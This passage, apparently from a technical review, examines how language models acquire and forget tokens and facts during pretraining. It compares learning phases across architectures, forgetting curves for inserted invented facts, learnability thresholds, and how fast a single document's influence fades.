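Together, the other four features add little. They are the length of the context, how common its words are, how varied the token's usual contexts are, and the token's part of speech.

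The halfway rule probably accounts for some of the impressive 76%. In the Canberra example, halfway was a probability of about 0.3%. A token that makes up 1% of the corpus passes that mark as soon as the model has learned overall token frequencies, before it has learned anything about the context. For common tokens, the rule therefore partly measures when the model learns unigrams.

The rule can also give an early date to a token that the model never learns. Chang and colleagues examined 122 cases in both the earliest 1% to be acquired and the least likely 1% by 5-gram counts. In 96% of them, the loss never improved on chance by more than 5%. The rule dates acquisition to when the model has made half of its improvement, so a tiny improvement early in training was enough to produce an early date.

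As the forgetting column shows, frequency predicts when a model acquires a token much better than it predicts whether the model's predictions later get worse. The correlation between acquisition date and forgetting is only 0.14, so a developer who can forecast when a token is learned still knows little about how stable that learning will be. However, forgetting is not random, since forgetting scores in different runs had a correlation of 0.79.

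When a model's accuracy drops later in pretraining, it can recover. Chang and colleagues examined 269 tokens with some of the highest forgetting scores and some of the lowest final losses. For 92% of them, the loss rose suddenly and later fell again.

Predictions for the same token suddenly improve or worsen at a similar point in every run. The examples in a particular batch can't explain this, because each run shuffled the data differently. Chang and colleagues conclude that some learning depends on what the model has learned before, though this doesn't show which abilities depend on which. Such dependence would limit any forecast that treats tokens separately, as the 1/p rule does.

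### The same phases in different models

These results come from transformers, and Chang and colleagues used only one model size. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested whether other models go through the same stages. They analyzed 1,418 checkpoints from several models, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and versions of GPT-2 trained on a different corpus.

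They also trained 18 small models, six each with the Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures. Mamba and RWKV keep a running summary of the text and update it with each token, whereas a transformer uses all the earlier tokens directly. The models received the same text at the same training steps.

For each checkpoint, they tried to predict the log-probability that the model gives to a word in a sentence, using tens of thousands of sentences that were in none of the training corpora. They used three pieces of information: the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words. The phases were the same in every model:

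- At first, the influence of word frequency rises sharply to a peak. The influence of similarity in meaning rises too, while that of 5-gram probability stays at zero or slightly below.
- Then the influence of frequency falls and that of 5-gram probability climbs.
- Finally, all three change more slowly and begin to level off.

At the peak of the frequency phase, the three measures together explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The model at 98% had learned little beyond how common each word is. The share fell afterwards, but these crude measures still explained more than 50% of the variance even in the largest fully trained model, which has billions of parameters. Michaelov and colleagues found that trained models still give common words more probability than 5-gram counts would justify.

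Models can start with simple statistics and still show an early effect of meaning, because much of this effect can come from pairs of words that tend to occur in the same passage, such as "doctor" and "hospital". Such pairs are also second-order statistics, but tests based on neighbouring tokens don't measure them.

For forecasting, the order of the phases is much more reliable than their timing. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models generally entered them later. Counting tokens instead of steps doesn't remove the inconsistency in timing, because the models trained on the second corpus processed about a quarter as many tokens per step as Pythia and still generally entered the phases in fewer steps. Differences in learning rate and warm-up may explain some of this variation. A developer could therefore expect a new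 model to go through the phases in the same order, but would have to monitor its training to learn when each one starts.

There is also less evidence for the newer architectures. The Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, which is enough to observe the early phases but not what happens later in a long run.

### Abstract categories before specific ones

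Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, tested whether models start with specific word combinations and generalize from them, or start with broad categories and refine them. They found that broad categories come first, which at first seems to conflict with the evidence above.

They trained tiny transformers on an artificial language with four categories of 40 words each, M, N, P and Q, which always appear in that order. Half of the N words can be followed only by half of the P words, and each quarter of the P words can be followed only by one particular quarter of the Q words. Each sentence also starts or ends with a word from a fifth category of 10 words, so the model can't rely on absolute position.

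In the most closely examined run, the model had learned the four broad categories by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. The average over another 100 models showed the same order, as did models trained on languages with the categories rearranged.

Before they learned the subdivisions, the models overgeneralized. In one model at step 15,000, the 40 most probable words after a P word were exactly the 40 Q words, but some that never follow that P word in the language ranked above words that do. Similarly, a model may have learned that a city comes next but not which city.

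This doesn't contradict the simplicity bias as Belrose and colleagues define it. They measure a pattern's complexity by the number of tokens it involves. In this language, a P word alone determines which quarter of the Q words can follow. A table of word pairs therefore contains the broad categories, the halves and the quarters, and the theory doesn't predict which a model should learn first.

The models seem to have learned these patterns in order of how much each lowers the loss. Knowing that a Q word comes next narrows the choice from the language's 170 words to 40, which lowers the loss from about 5.1 to 3.7 nats. Knowing the right half, and then the right quarter, each lower it by another 0.7 nats. The halves help the model predict both P and Q words, but the quarters help only with Q words, so the halves lower the overall loss more.

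So a pattern can be simple in at least two senses. It can involve few tokens, or it can make few distinctions between them. Unigram statistics are simple in the first sense, but a model needs a separate number for every word to reproduce them. Predicting that the next word is a noun requires some context but ignores the differences between nouns. A model can learn simple patterns first in both senses.

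Models can also learn grammatical rules, which may depend on the linear order of words or on the hierarchical structure of the sentence. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) points out that models learn the hierarchical rule after the linear one, and only in some runs, although earlier work argued that transformers tend to learn the hierarchical rule because it is simpler. The paper argues that the training data determines which rule a model ends up following. If so, a developer needs to look at the corpus to rank patterns by simplicity.

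Wang and colleagues' evidence doesn't justify their claim that language models can't start by learning how to assemble pieces of words into words. Their networks had one layer and represented each word with four numbers, so they had little capacity for fine distinctions. The language they trained on also uses all the words within a category equally often. In real text, some specific combinations are extremely common, and models learn them early. Chang and colleagues' models were repeating "of the first" well before they could write a coherent sentence.

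### Circuits that change while the score stays the same

All these tests measure a model's predictions. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, instead studied a neuron inside the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The neuron is active when the text is German. In the finished model, the neurons that continue common German trigrams depend on it. Together they form a circuit, a group of components that do one job.

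The model learned the trigrams and the German neuron early and at about the same time, around checkpoint 10, which is probably near step 500 if the numbering includes all of Pythia's early checkpoints. At first, the model predicted the trigrams about as well when Quirke and colleagues held the neuron at its average value for English text. As training went on, the same intervention increased the loss on the trigrams more and more, eventually more than doubling it.

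This reorganization did little to improve the model's predictions, since its loss on the trigrams had levelled off before the connection formed. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the connection stops the trigram neurons from responding to text in other languages, but they didn't test this. They chose trigrams that depend heavily on the German neuron, so the results may not hold for other trigrams.

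In one language model, researchers found 229 neurons that distinguished German from English well at some point in training. Most stopped doing so within a few checkpoints. Disabling them had hardly any effect on the model's loss, so it is unclear why the model developed them.

These results are consistent with models learning simple statistics first. The model learned the trigrams early and later changed how it produced them. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether it learned German word frequencies before the trigrams. But the gradual change complicates Michaud's proposal that models acquire discrete skills suddenly. Even the sudden early improvement may come from the optimizer, because it happened during Pythia's learning-rate warm-up, when the model was improving at almost everything.

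Forecasters who track only a model's score can miss a change in how it produces the answer. For example, a model may keep completing a German phrase correctly while becoming dependent on a component that later training could alter.

### Reordering the data

Most of the models above trained on shuffled text, so the phases could depend on the mixture staying the same throughout training. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested this by training Pythia models on the same passages in different orders. One order was random, and the other three ran from low to high by the average frequency of a passage's words, by the age at which people typically learn those words, or by the variety of its verbs. Elgaar and Amiri trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens in all four orders, and a 1-billion-parameter model in two of them.

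Elgaar and Amiri calculated 14 measures of the model's weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that divides a sequence of measurements into a few recurring states. They did this only for the 14-million-parameter models. These states are the phases in this study, and they are different from the n-gram phases.

The models went through the same sequence of states under all four data orders, but spent different amounts of time in each state. Sorting by word frequency kept them longer in the second state, while the other two sorted orders kept them longer in the third. This suggests that changing the order of the data changes when the states occur without adding new ones.

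That conclusion partly reflects the method. Elgaar and Amiri fixed the number of states at five and fitted all the orders together, so the model could easily have merged a small phase that occurs in only one order into a shared state. No similar test covers the n-gram phases, although a sufficiently extreme order would presumably disrupt them. For example, a model trained only on computer code for its first thousand steps can't learn the word frequencies of English novels during those steps.

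The sorted orders came fairly close to that. Sorting from rare to common words put much of the GitHub code first, medical abstracts near the middle and a lot of general web text last. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of simpler language from the effect of changing the subject.

Reordering also affected the models' final accuracy, though not consistently. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, but did not help at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points.

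Individual facts should be more sensitive to data order than these broad phases are. In the run sorted by word frequency, the model would see a fact that appears only in medical abstracts mostly around the middle of training, whichever phase it was in. To forecast when the model learns that fact, a developer would need to know when those abstracts appear as well as how many there are.

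## Inserting invented facts into a training run

Released checkpoints can show roughly when a model learned a fact, but not how much each exposure contributed. Real facts appear in training data at irregular intervals and in many wordings, and related facts can help the model learn them. Researchers who insert invented facts can choose how often each one appears, at which training steps, and in what words.

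Earlier work on forgetting trained models on facts alone. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, on 23 groups of real facts, such as people's native languages. They trained on one group at a time, in repeated cycles. Models that started from random parameters mostly forgot each group once they moved on to the next. Pretrained models also forgot at first, but kept more with every cycle. In ordinary pretraining, though, a fact takes up a sentence or two in a batch of unrelated text, rather than a block of 50,000 sentences.

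Chang, Park and colleagues came much closer to these conditions. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects in the style of Wikipedia articles, and prepared 1,800 verbatim, paraphrased and combined probes. They then resumed training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Each batch had 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. They inserted each passage at the front of a sequence and cut the same number of tokens from the end.

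They divided the passages into three groups of 40:

- passages that the model saw once, at the start;
- passages that it saw ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart;
- passages that it saw ten times, 100 steps apart, in a different wording each time.

After 1,000 steps, training continued on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps. All the checkpoints trained on the same text, which came from a later part of OLMo's data and was new to each of them.

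The design has some weaknesses. Each group had its own 40 passages, so differences between groups could partly reflect differences between the passages. GPT-4's paraphrases also drop some details. In the published example about the government of Mars, one probe ends in "Mars' inhabitants", but the paraphrased passage never mentions them. Some probes that should require combining several sentences only restate one. One such probe tests whether the model learned that the government launched an "interplanetary digital initiative", which the passage states in a single sentence.

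### Gain and retention

OLMo's optimizer uses momentum, which carries part of each update into later steps, so the effect of one batch builds up gradually. Chang, Park and colleagues therefore take the highest log-probability of the answer in the 50 steps after an exposure. They define the gain per exposure, which they call effectivity, as this peak minus the log-probability just before the exposure.

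Retention, which they call retainability, compares what is left with the total gain from all exposures:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)) / (ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before))

Here ℓ(before) is the log-probability before the first exposure, ℓ(peak) is its peak after the last exposure, and ℓ(t) is its value t steps after that peak. Retention is 1 at the peak and 0 when the whole gain is gone.

A model can keep much of its gain in log-probability and still not produce the answer. Suppose ten exposures raise the log-probability of an answer from −6 to −2 nats, and it then falls to −4. Retention is 50%, but the probability has gone from 0.2% to 13.5% and back down to 1.8%. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports this in a model that learned new facts one after another from repeated statements. For the facts it could no longer answer any question about, the model still had about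 69% of the gain in log-probability. Most of its wrong answers gave the newest fact.

Taking the peak also makes the gain look slightly too large, and this bias matters most when the gain is small. Log-probabilities fluctuate from step to step, so the highest of 50 values will usually be above the starting value even if the model has learned nothing. Retention then falls in the first few steps partly because it is measured from an unusually high point.

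### What one exposure adds

Each exposure sharply raised the average log-probability of the answers, which then declined until the next exposure. The rise was largest on verbatim probes, smaller on paraphrased ones and smallest on combined ones. The gains accumulated over repeated exposures because the model kept part of each gain until the next exposure.

The first exposure added the most, and each later one added a smaller, roughly constant amount. The toy model of one fact predicts nearly constant gains while the answer is still very improbable, but it doesn't predict the larger first gain. Perhaps the first exposure also teaches the language model the unfamiliar names and the subject of the passage.

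The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, even when both started from the same learning rate. The amount of earlier training made no clear difference across the three checkpoints, which are about 7%, 20% and 61% of the way through the larger model's training. This supports the toy model's assumption that the timing of an exposure doesn't matter, at least over that range. The falling learning rate could have hidden an improvement in later checkpoints, but Chang, Park and colleagues still found none when they trained all three at the same constant rate.

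In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) got a different result with the same passages plus a few more. They inserted each passage ten times while training OLMo checkpoints on medical abstracts. Later checkpoints learned less about the invented subjects and lost more of their accuracy on six general tests. The pattern held for other learning rates and batch sizes, and for general web text.

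Kim and colleagues link the decline to the feed-forward layers, which many researchers think store facts. As pretraining goes on, the model relies on fewer of the patterns stored in these layers, so new facts may overwrite old ones more often. The final checkpoint learned more and forgot less when the team strengthened its least active patterns. It still did worse than an earlier checkpoint that used a similar range of patterns, so the narrowing range can't be the whole explanation.

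The two studies may not contradict each other, because Kim and colleagues measured learning at the end of training, after some forgetting. Later checkpoints might learn just as much from each exposure but forget it faster. Chang, Park and colleagues found some evidence for this in their runs at a constant learning rate, where the latest checkpoint forgot verbatim passages, tested with verbatim probes, faster than the earliest did. A developer who adds facts late in a run therefore shouldn't assume that the model will retain them as well as it would have earlier.

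### How fast the gain fades

When Chang, Park and colleagues plotted retention against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak, the points fell close to a straight line. In symbols,

R(t₂) − R(t₁) = −a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

The decay constant a is the share of the original gain that the model loses each time the interval grows tenfold. With a = 0.25, it loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. These are the constants for the 7-billion-parameter model:

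| Repeated passages | Probes | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Verbatim | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Verbatim | Paraphrased | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Verbatim | Combined | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased | Verbatim | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrased | Paraphrased | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased | Combined | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

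Identical repeats produced larger gains on all three kinds of probe, but the gains faded faster. By step 2,000, the two groups had improved by similar amounts. Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why removing duplicates from a corpus improves models.

The evidence for that explanation is fairly weak. Paraphrased passages faded more slowly in seven of the nine comparisons in the table, at the same rate in one, and faster in another. In the 1-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, they faded slightly faster on two kinds of probe and at the same rate on the third. With smaller batches, paraphrasing had no consistent advantage even in the larger model.

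Varied wording may help a model use a fact more than it helps the model retain it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with invented biographies. When they gave an 8-billion-parameter model only a person's name, it picked the right details more often if it had seen varied wordings rather than identical copies. When they gave it the rest of the biography, accuracy was 100% with identical copies and 89% with varied wordings. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on varied wordings couldn't write out the details from the name alone. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes earlier findings on paraphrasing as conflicting.

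The latest checkpoint forgot identical passages more slowly because its learning rate was lower (0.000101, compared with 0.000280 at the earliest checkpoint), and smaller updates disturb earlier ones less. With a constant learning rate, the later checkpoints no longer had this advantage. Forecasting retention therefore requires knowing the learning-rate schedule as well as the number of steps. A 2026 run with documents seen only once tests this more directly.

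### From a slope to complete loss

Chang, Park and colleagues describe this forgetting as a power law, but a straight line against log time is logarithmic decay, which reaches zero after a finite time. In a power law, the logarithm of retention would fall in a straight line against log time, and retention would approach zero without reaching it.

They extended their fitted lines to the point where retention would reach zero. For identical repeats and verbatim probes at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, that point is 11.02 in units of "log(Tokens)", but they don't name the base. Base e would give about 61,000 tokens, far less than one batch, while base 10 would give about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps.

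The decay constant for the same case is 0.25, so the fitted line is

R(t) = 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000/t)

This starts at about 100% after two or three steps, as it should. With a natural logarithm, the same numbers would give retention above 100% for the first 450 steps, so the decay constant must also be for a base-10 logarithm.

The run lasted only about 1,600 steps after the last exposure, when the line gives a retention of 30%. The point of complete loss is about 16 times as far out. To see how much this depends on the shape of the curve, we can draw a power law that agrees with the line at steps 100 and 1,000:

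| Steps since the last peak | Logarithmic decay | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 35% |
| 1,600 | 30% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 20% |
| 25,000 | 0% | 16% |
| 100,000 | −15% | 12% |

Between steps 100 and 1,600, the curves are never more than about two percentage points apart, so measurements over that range can hardly distinguish them. The power law fits badly in the first few steps, where it gives more than 100%, but a small change to the formula would fix that without affecting later values much. The logarithmic line can't hold forever, because at 100,000 steps it implies that the model gives the answer less probability than it did before seeing the passage.

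Small errors in the decay constant also matter. If retention at step 100 stays at 60%, lowering the constant from 0.25 to 0.23 moves the point of complete loss to about 41,000 steps, and raising it to 0.27 moves that point to about 17,000.

The published estimates vary accordingly. For paraphrased passages and paraphrased probes, the estimated point of complete loss is about 275 billion tokens for the earliest checkpoint, 87 billion for the middle one and 295 billion for the latest. Nothing about the checkpoints explains why the middle one forgets three times as fast. Estimates for the smaller model are generally lower, which suggests that larger models retain facts for longer. However, the curves for the smaller model's 170-billion-token checkpoint were so unstable that Chang, Park and colleagues left out nearly all the estimates.

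### Smaller batches

Chang, Park and colleagues also cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128. Each exposure then produced a larger gain, presumably because the passage made up a larger share of its batch, but forgetting was usually faster. At the middle checkpoint, the decay constant for identical repeats and verbatim probes rose from 0.25 to 0.31, and the predicted point of complete loss fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion.

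Most of this 37-fold drop in tokens comes from the number of updates the model makes while reading them, since a step with the smaller batch covers only a sixteenth as many tokens. Counted in steps, complete loss moves from about 25,000 to about 10,800, a factor of 2.3.

They conclude that large batches help models acquire more facts, because models can then retain facts that appear less often. But smaller batches produced larger gains, and the experiment doesn't show which effect matters more over a whole run. They also reset the optimizer for the small-batch runs, so batch size wasn't the only difference. And they kept the original learning rates, although developers would normally lower the rate for a batch that small.

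### The learnability threshold

Chang, Park and colleagues use the forgetting curve to explain why models fail to learn many rare facts. Their argument has these steps:

1. An exposure raises the log-probability of a fact's answer.
2. The gain fades while the model trains on other text, and after a certain interval it is completely gone.
3. If the next exposure comes later than that, the model starts again from its original level.
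4. One exposure is usually not enough to make the model produce the answer.
5. A fact whose exposures are always further apart than this interval therefore never accumulates enough gain, however long the run.

They call this interval the learnability threshold. Facts that recur within it should accumulate gains, and the most common ones should reach a high probability first. On this view, larger and more varied corpora help because they bring more facts within the threshold.

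If the threshold were known, a developer could forecast whether a model would learn a fact by counting the fact's mentions in the training data. OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 2.46 trillion tokens. With a threshold of 105 billion tokens, the model would need at least 23 evenly spaced mentions of a fact. But the published estimates of this model's threshold range from about 72 billion to 1.15 trillion tokens, so the minimum could be anywhere from 2 to 34 mentions.

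Chang, Park and colleagues did not observe the threshold in this experiment. They spaced all repeated exposures 100 steps apart, so they never tested what happens when a passage returns after the model should have lost it. They acknowledge that the real threshold may differ from their estimates, and they expect it to vary between facts, depending on how many related facts the corpus contains and whether the information changes over time.

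Even if the threshold exists, a fact that comes up often enough to meet it may never become known. Suppose that each exposure adds the same gain and that each gain fades separately along the logarithmic curve in the table. If a fact comes up every 2,500 steps, ten times as often as the 25,000-step threshold requires, old gains eventually disappear as fast as new ones arrive, and the total just before each exposure levels off at 86% of a single gain. With an exposure every 100 steps, it levels off at about 27 gains. The fact's frequency thus limits how well the model can know it, much as in the toy model with forgetting.

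With the power law from the same table, the total gain keeps growing without leveling off. If a fact appears every 25,000 steps, the model has about 1.2 gains left from the first ten exposures when the eleventh arrives. It would learn even a very rare fact if the run were long enough. So whether the model learns a rare fact eventually or never depends on the part of the forgetting curve that Chang, Park and colleagues didn't measure.

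Uneven spacing would also make any threshold less sharp. If mentions fall at random, about 63% of the gaps are shorter than the threshold when the average gap equals it, and 39% are when the average gap is twice as long. A fact could therefore accumulate some gain when its mentions happen to cluster and lose it later.

### Evidence from longer gaps

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) followed inserted text for much longer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo checkpoint on questions from four standard tests, showing it each question four times. Its accuracy on these tests rose by an average of 17 percentage points, but 87% of that increase was gone after another 25,000 steps of ordinary training. On two of the tests, the remaining increase was no longer statistically significant.

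Bordt and colleagues' checkpoint must have been at about 1.6 trillion tokens, judging from the length of the run, which is close to the latest checkpoint that Chang, Park and colleagues used. The logarithmic curve for identical repeats at that latest checkpoint predicts 11% retention after 25,000 steps, and Bordt and colleagues found 13%. The two figures may be close by luck, since one measures log-probability and the other accuracy. But the match suggests that the fitted curve can give a reasonable estimate well beyond the steps used to fit it, though it doesn't confirm that retention reaches zero.

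Bordt and colleagues did find complete forgetting, as measured by accuracy, in a much smaller model with 124 million parameters. They repeated some questions 144 times early in the run. After about 12.5 billion more tokens, the model was no more accurate on these questions than on questions it had never seen. The correct answers could still have kept a small gain in log-probability, because such a gain wouldn't necessarily change which answer the model picked. When they kept training the model on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before it was complete. New text therefore seems to cause much of the forgetting, which may explain why some earlier studies that reused their data found lasting memory.

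Bordt and colleagues also identify weight decay as a mechanism that could eventually remove old gains. Many optimizers use it to shrink every parameter slightly at each step, which shrinks the direct contribution of every earlier update by the same proportion. With a learning rate of 0.000237, as at the middle OLMo checkpoint, and a weight-decay setting of 0.1, a common choice, that contribution falls by about 63% over 42,000 steps. Actual forgetting was faster than this in all their tests and also occurred without weight decay.

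This makes the power law's endless tail less plausible and partly supports the threshold argument. If the gaps between exposures are long enough, the model probably loses nearly all of the direct gain on a rare fact. But weight decay produces a gradual decline, not a sharp threshold, and an early update can still affect the model indirectly by changing how it learns from later text.

Bordt and colleagues also found that, in their small models, questions spread evenly through training left a stronger effect than questions concentrated near the end. A simple forgetting curve doesn't easily explain this, because if gains only added up and faded, the questions near the end should have had the stronger effect. Spacing seems to make the memory more durable, at least when the gaps aren't too long. A curve measured after ten exposures in quick succession could therefore overestimate how fast the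 model forgets a fact whose mentions are further apart.

Wei and colleagues left even wider gaps between copies. They inserted some texts four times at random points in a run of 500 billion tokens, with an average gap of about 100 billion tokens, or 48,000 steps. After training, they tried to distinguish the inserted texts from similar ones that the 8-billion-parameter model had never seen. For biographies inserted four times, the best method ranked an inserted text above an unseen one 69% of the time, compared with 57% for biographies inserted once and 50% for guessing.

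These texts left a trace even though the average gap was close to the 105-billion-token estimate, but that doesn't prove that the gains accumulated. The trace could come mostly from the last copy, which is on average 100 billion tokens from the end of training when four copies are placed at random, compared with 250 billion for a single copy. To test the threshold properly, researchers would need to fix the time of the last exposure and vary only the number and spacing of the earlier ones.

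The threshold argument also assumes that rare and common facts differ mainly in how often they appear. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) suggests another difference. In further training on documents about people, places and other entities, models learned little about those that were rare in the original corpus, and quickly forgot what they did learn. For some entities, they never learned the new facts. A model may know too little about a rare subject to learn much from each new exposure, so the gain could be too small even if the exposures come close together. Frequency alone still doesn't determine whether a model learns a particular fact, since Gottesman and colleagues found that models also learn some facts mentioned only one to ten times in 20,000 steps.

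## How fast a document seen once is forgotten

Chang, Park and colleagues followed their invented facts for fewer than 2,000 steps after the last exposure, and they fitted their forgetting curves to passages repeated ten times. Many documents in a training corpus appear only once and are followed by many thousands more steps. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tracked single exposures to real documents for up to 23,600 steps. They measured what one document does to a model because they wanted to find out whether an outsider can tell that the model was trained on it, which matters in copyright disputes.

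### Two runs and a coin flip

Ai2 pretrained its OLMo 2 1B model on 4 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training, while lowering the learning rate linearly to zero. This stage has 23,852 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. Ai2 released the starting checkpoint, the optimizer state, the data and the random seed that sets the data order. Banaei and colleagues repeated the stage with the same text in the same order, but replaced 0.2% of the text chunks with their own documents. Ai2's published run is the control, because it produced almost the same model without those documents.

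They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict before the stage began. They randomly chose one document from each pair to include in training. Most of the documents were arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages or posts from the question-and-answer sites of StackExchange. To screen the documents that were supposed to be new to the model, the team searched all 8.3 terabytes of OLMo's training data and dropped any candidate that shared at least 40 consecutive words with it.

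They then calculated

gain(d) = average log-probability per token of d in the new model − the same average in the control

effect = gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner)

Suppose an inserted paper scores −2.43 in the new model and −2.50 in the control, a gain of 0.07. If its partner gains 0.04, the effect is 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.03. Subtracting the control's score removes the document's own difficulty, and subtracting the partner's gain removes whatever the new model learned about papers of that kind in general. The partners still differ in other ways, but the coin flip makes those differences random, so they average out over thousands of pairs.

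Earlier work shows why the control is needed. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) inserted a special batch into the training of a 2.7-billion-parameter model and measured how much of the batch the model had memorized as training continued. The share fell towards a floor above zero. Without a control, that floor could reflect lasting memory or text that the model would have predicted correctly anyway.

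### A small average effect that varies widely

At the end of the stage, the average effect over 4,832 pairs with a single exposure was 0.0221 nats per token. That raises the probability of a typical token by about 2%, for example from 10% to 10.2%. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, the effect adds up to 22 nats, which makes the whole text about four billion times as likely.

The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, but the standard deviation of the effect was 0.0309, larger than the effect itself. With a single threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the held-out documents, Banaei and colleagues could identify only 3.8% of the inserted ones, even with a nearly perfect control. But with 13 matched pairs, they had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. So the average effect of an exposure is quite predictable, unlike the effect on a given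 document.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason why documents differ. They studied short passages that Pythia models can recite, and calculated whether updates from other training data pushed the model towards or away from each passage. For passages with more than five copies in the corpus, other updates tended to undo the memory, so the model needed the repetition. For passages with five copies or fewer, other updates had almost no effect on average.

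This explanation is plausible, but it follows partly from how the passages were selected. The team chose rare passages that the finished model could recite, which excluded any that other updates had overwritten. They also used only 32 passages of each kind per model, and they simulated the updates because Pythia's optimizer states are not available.

### Why the final checkpoint hides the forgetting

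If models forget, documents seen early in the stage should have a weaker effect at the end than documents seen late. Banaei and colleagues found only a slight difference. Over the first 90% of the stage, the final effect rose by 0.00036 nats per token for every 1,000 steps later that the model saw the document. At that rate, a document seen at step 20,000 would have an effect about 0.006 nats per token larger than one seen at step 2,000. This suggests that the model forgets very little, even over 45 billion tokens of other text.

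The intermediate checkpoints contradict this. Banaei and colleagues scored every document at 24 checkpoints of both runs. The effect stayed within 0.0011 of zero until the model trained on the document, then jumped, then declined. Both models trained on the same text after the single exposure to each document, so the decline can't come from the control catching up.

| When the model saw the document | Effect at the next checkpoint | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
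|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

A document seen early changes the model more because the learning rate is higher, but more training follows it, and these two effects nearly cancel. The average over all documents is 0.0221, so those seen in the middle of the stage must have ended somewhat higher, on average, than either group in the table.

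An effect measured only at the final checkpoint is the product of the model's initial gain and the fraction of that gain it kept. An effect of 0.018 could be left over from a large gain that mostly faded, or it could be nearly all of a small gain. To separate the two quantities, researchers also need a checkpoint from soon after the exposure.

The cancellation also depends on this learning-rate schedule. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and inserted the same kinds of text in different phases of the run. By the end, the models had retained less of the text from early phases than from late ones. A flat pattern in one run therefore may not recur in the next.

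### The shape of the curve

Banaei and colleagues also pooled all the single-exposure documents by the number of steps since exposure. The effect was 68% of its first measured value after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

These figures overstate retention. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the first measurement comes 495 steps after the exposure on average, and the true peak must have been higher. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports the loss soon after exposure, though for whole batches rather than single documents. The loss on a batch is lowest about 25 steps after the model trains on it, presumably because of momentum in the optimizer, and then rises sharply before slower forgetting begins.

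The fitted curves from Chang, Park and colleagues' experiment start much closer to the peak than the new measurements do. To allow a comparison, the table rescales both the logarithmic curve and the power law that agrees with it at steps 100 and 1,000 to 100% at step 495, and gives their values at the middle of each range.

| Steps since the exposure | Measured | Logarithmic decay | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
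| 1,000–2,000 | 68% | 72% | 77% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 39% | 41% | 58% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% | 15% | 46% |

The logarithmic curve is never more than four percentage points off, while the power law predicts far too much retention. The logarithmic curve is surprisingly accurate given that it was fitted to ten exposures to invented facts in a model seven times as large. Some of this accuracy is probably luck, because the learning rate in that experiment was more than three times as high as the highest one here. If the curve also holds for the first 495 steps, only about 43% of the true peak was left at the first measurement, and retention after 12,000 to 16,000 steps was about 8% of that peak, not 19%.

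The logarithmic curve underestimates retention for the earliest documents. At the end of the stage, about 22,000 steps after the model saw them, the curve gives a retention of about 4%, but the measured figure is 21%. This is slightly above the pooled figure for 12,000 to 16,000 steps. The two groups contain different documents, but forgetting seems to have almost stopped towards the end of the stage, when the learning rate was close to zero.

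### Counting learning rate instead of steps

If small updates disturb old memories less, a step late in the schedule should count for less than an early one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, measure forgetting this way. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model as a search engine. It learned to answer a query such as "nyt connections" with a code for the right web page, out of 201 million pages. For each pair of a query and a page, they added up the learning rates of all the steps after the exposure:

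Λ = η(t+1) + η(t+2) + … + η(T)

where η is the learning rate at a step, t is the step of the exposure and T is the last step. In one training round, the model kept the right page among its top ten answers as long as Λ was below about 0.29. It had forgotten half of the pairs by 0.42 and essentially all of them above 0.56.

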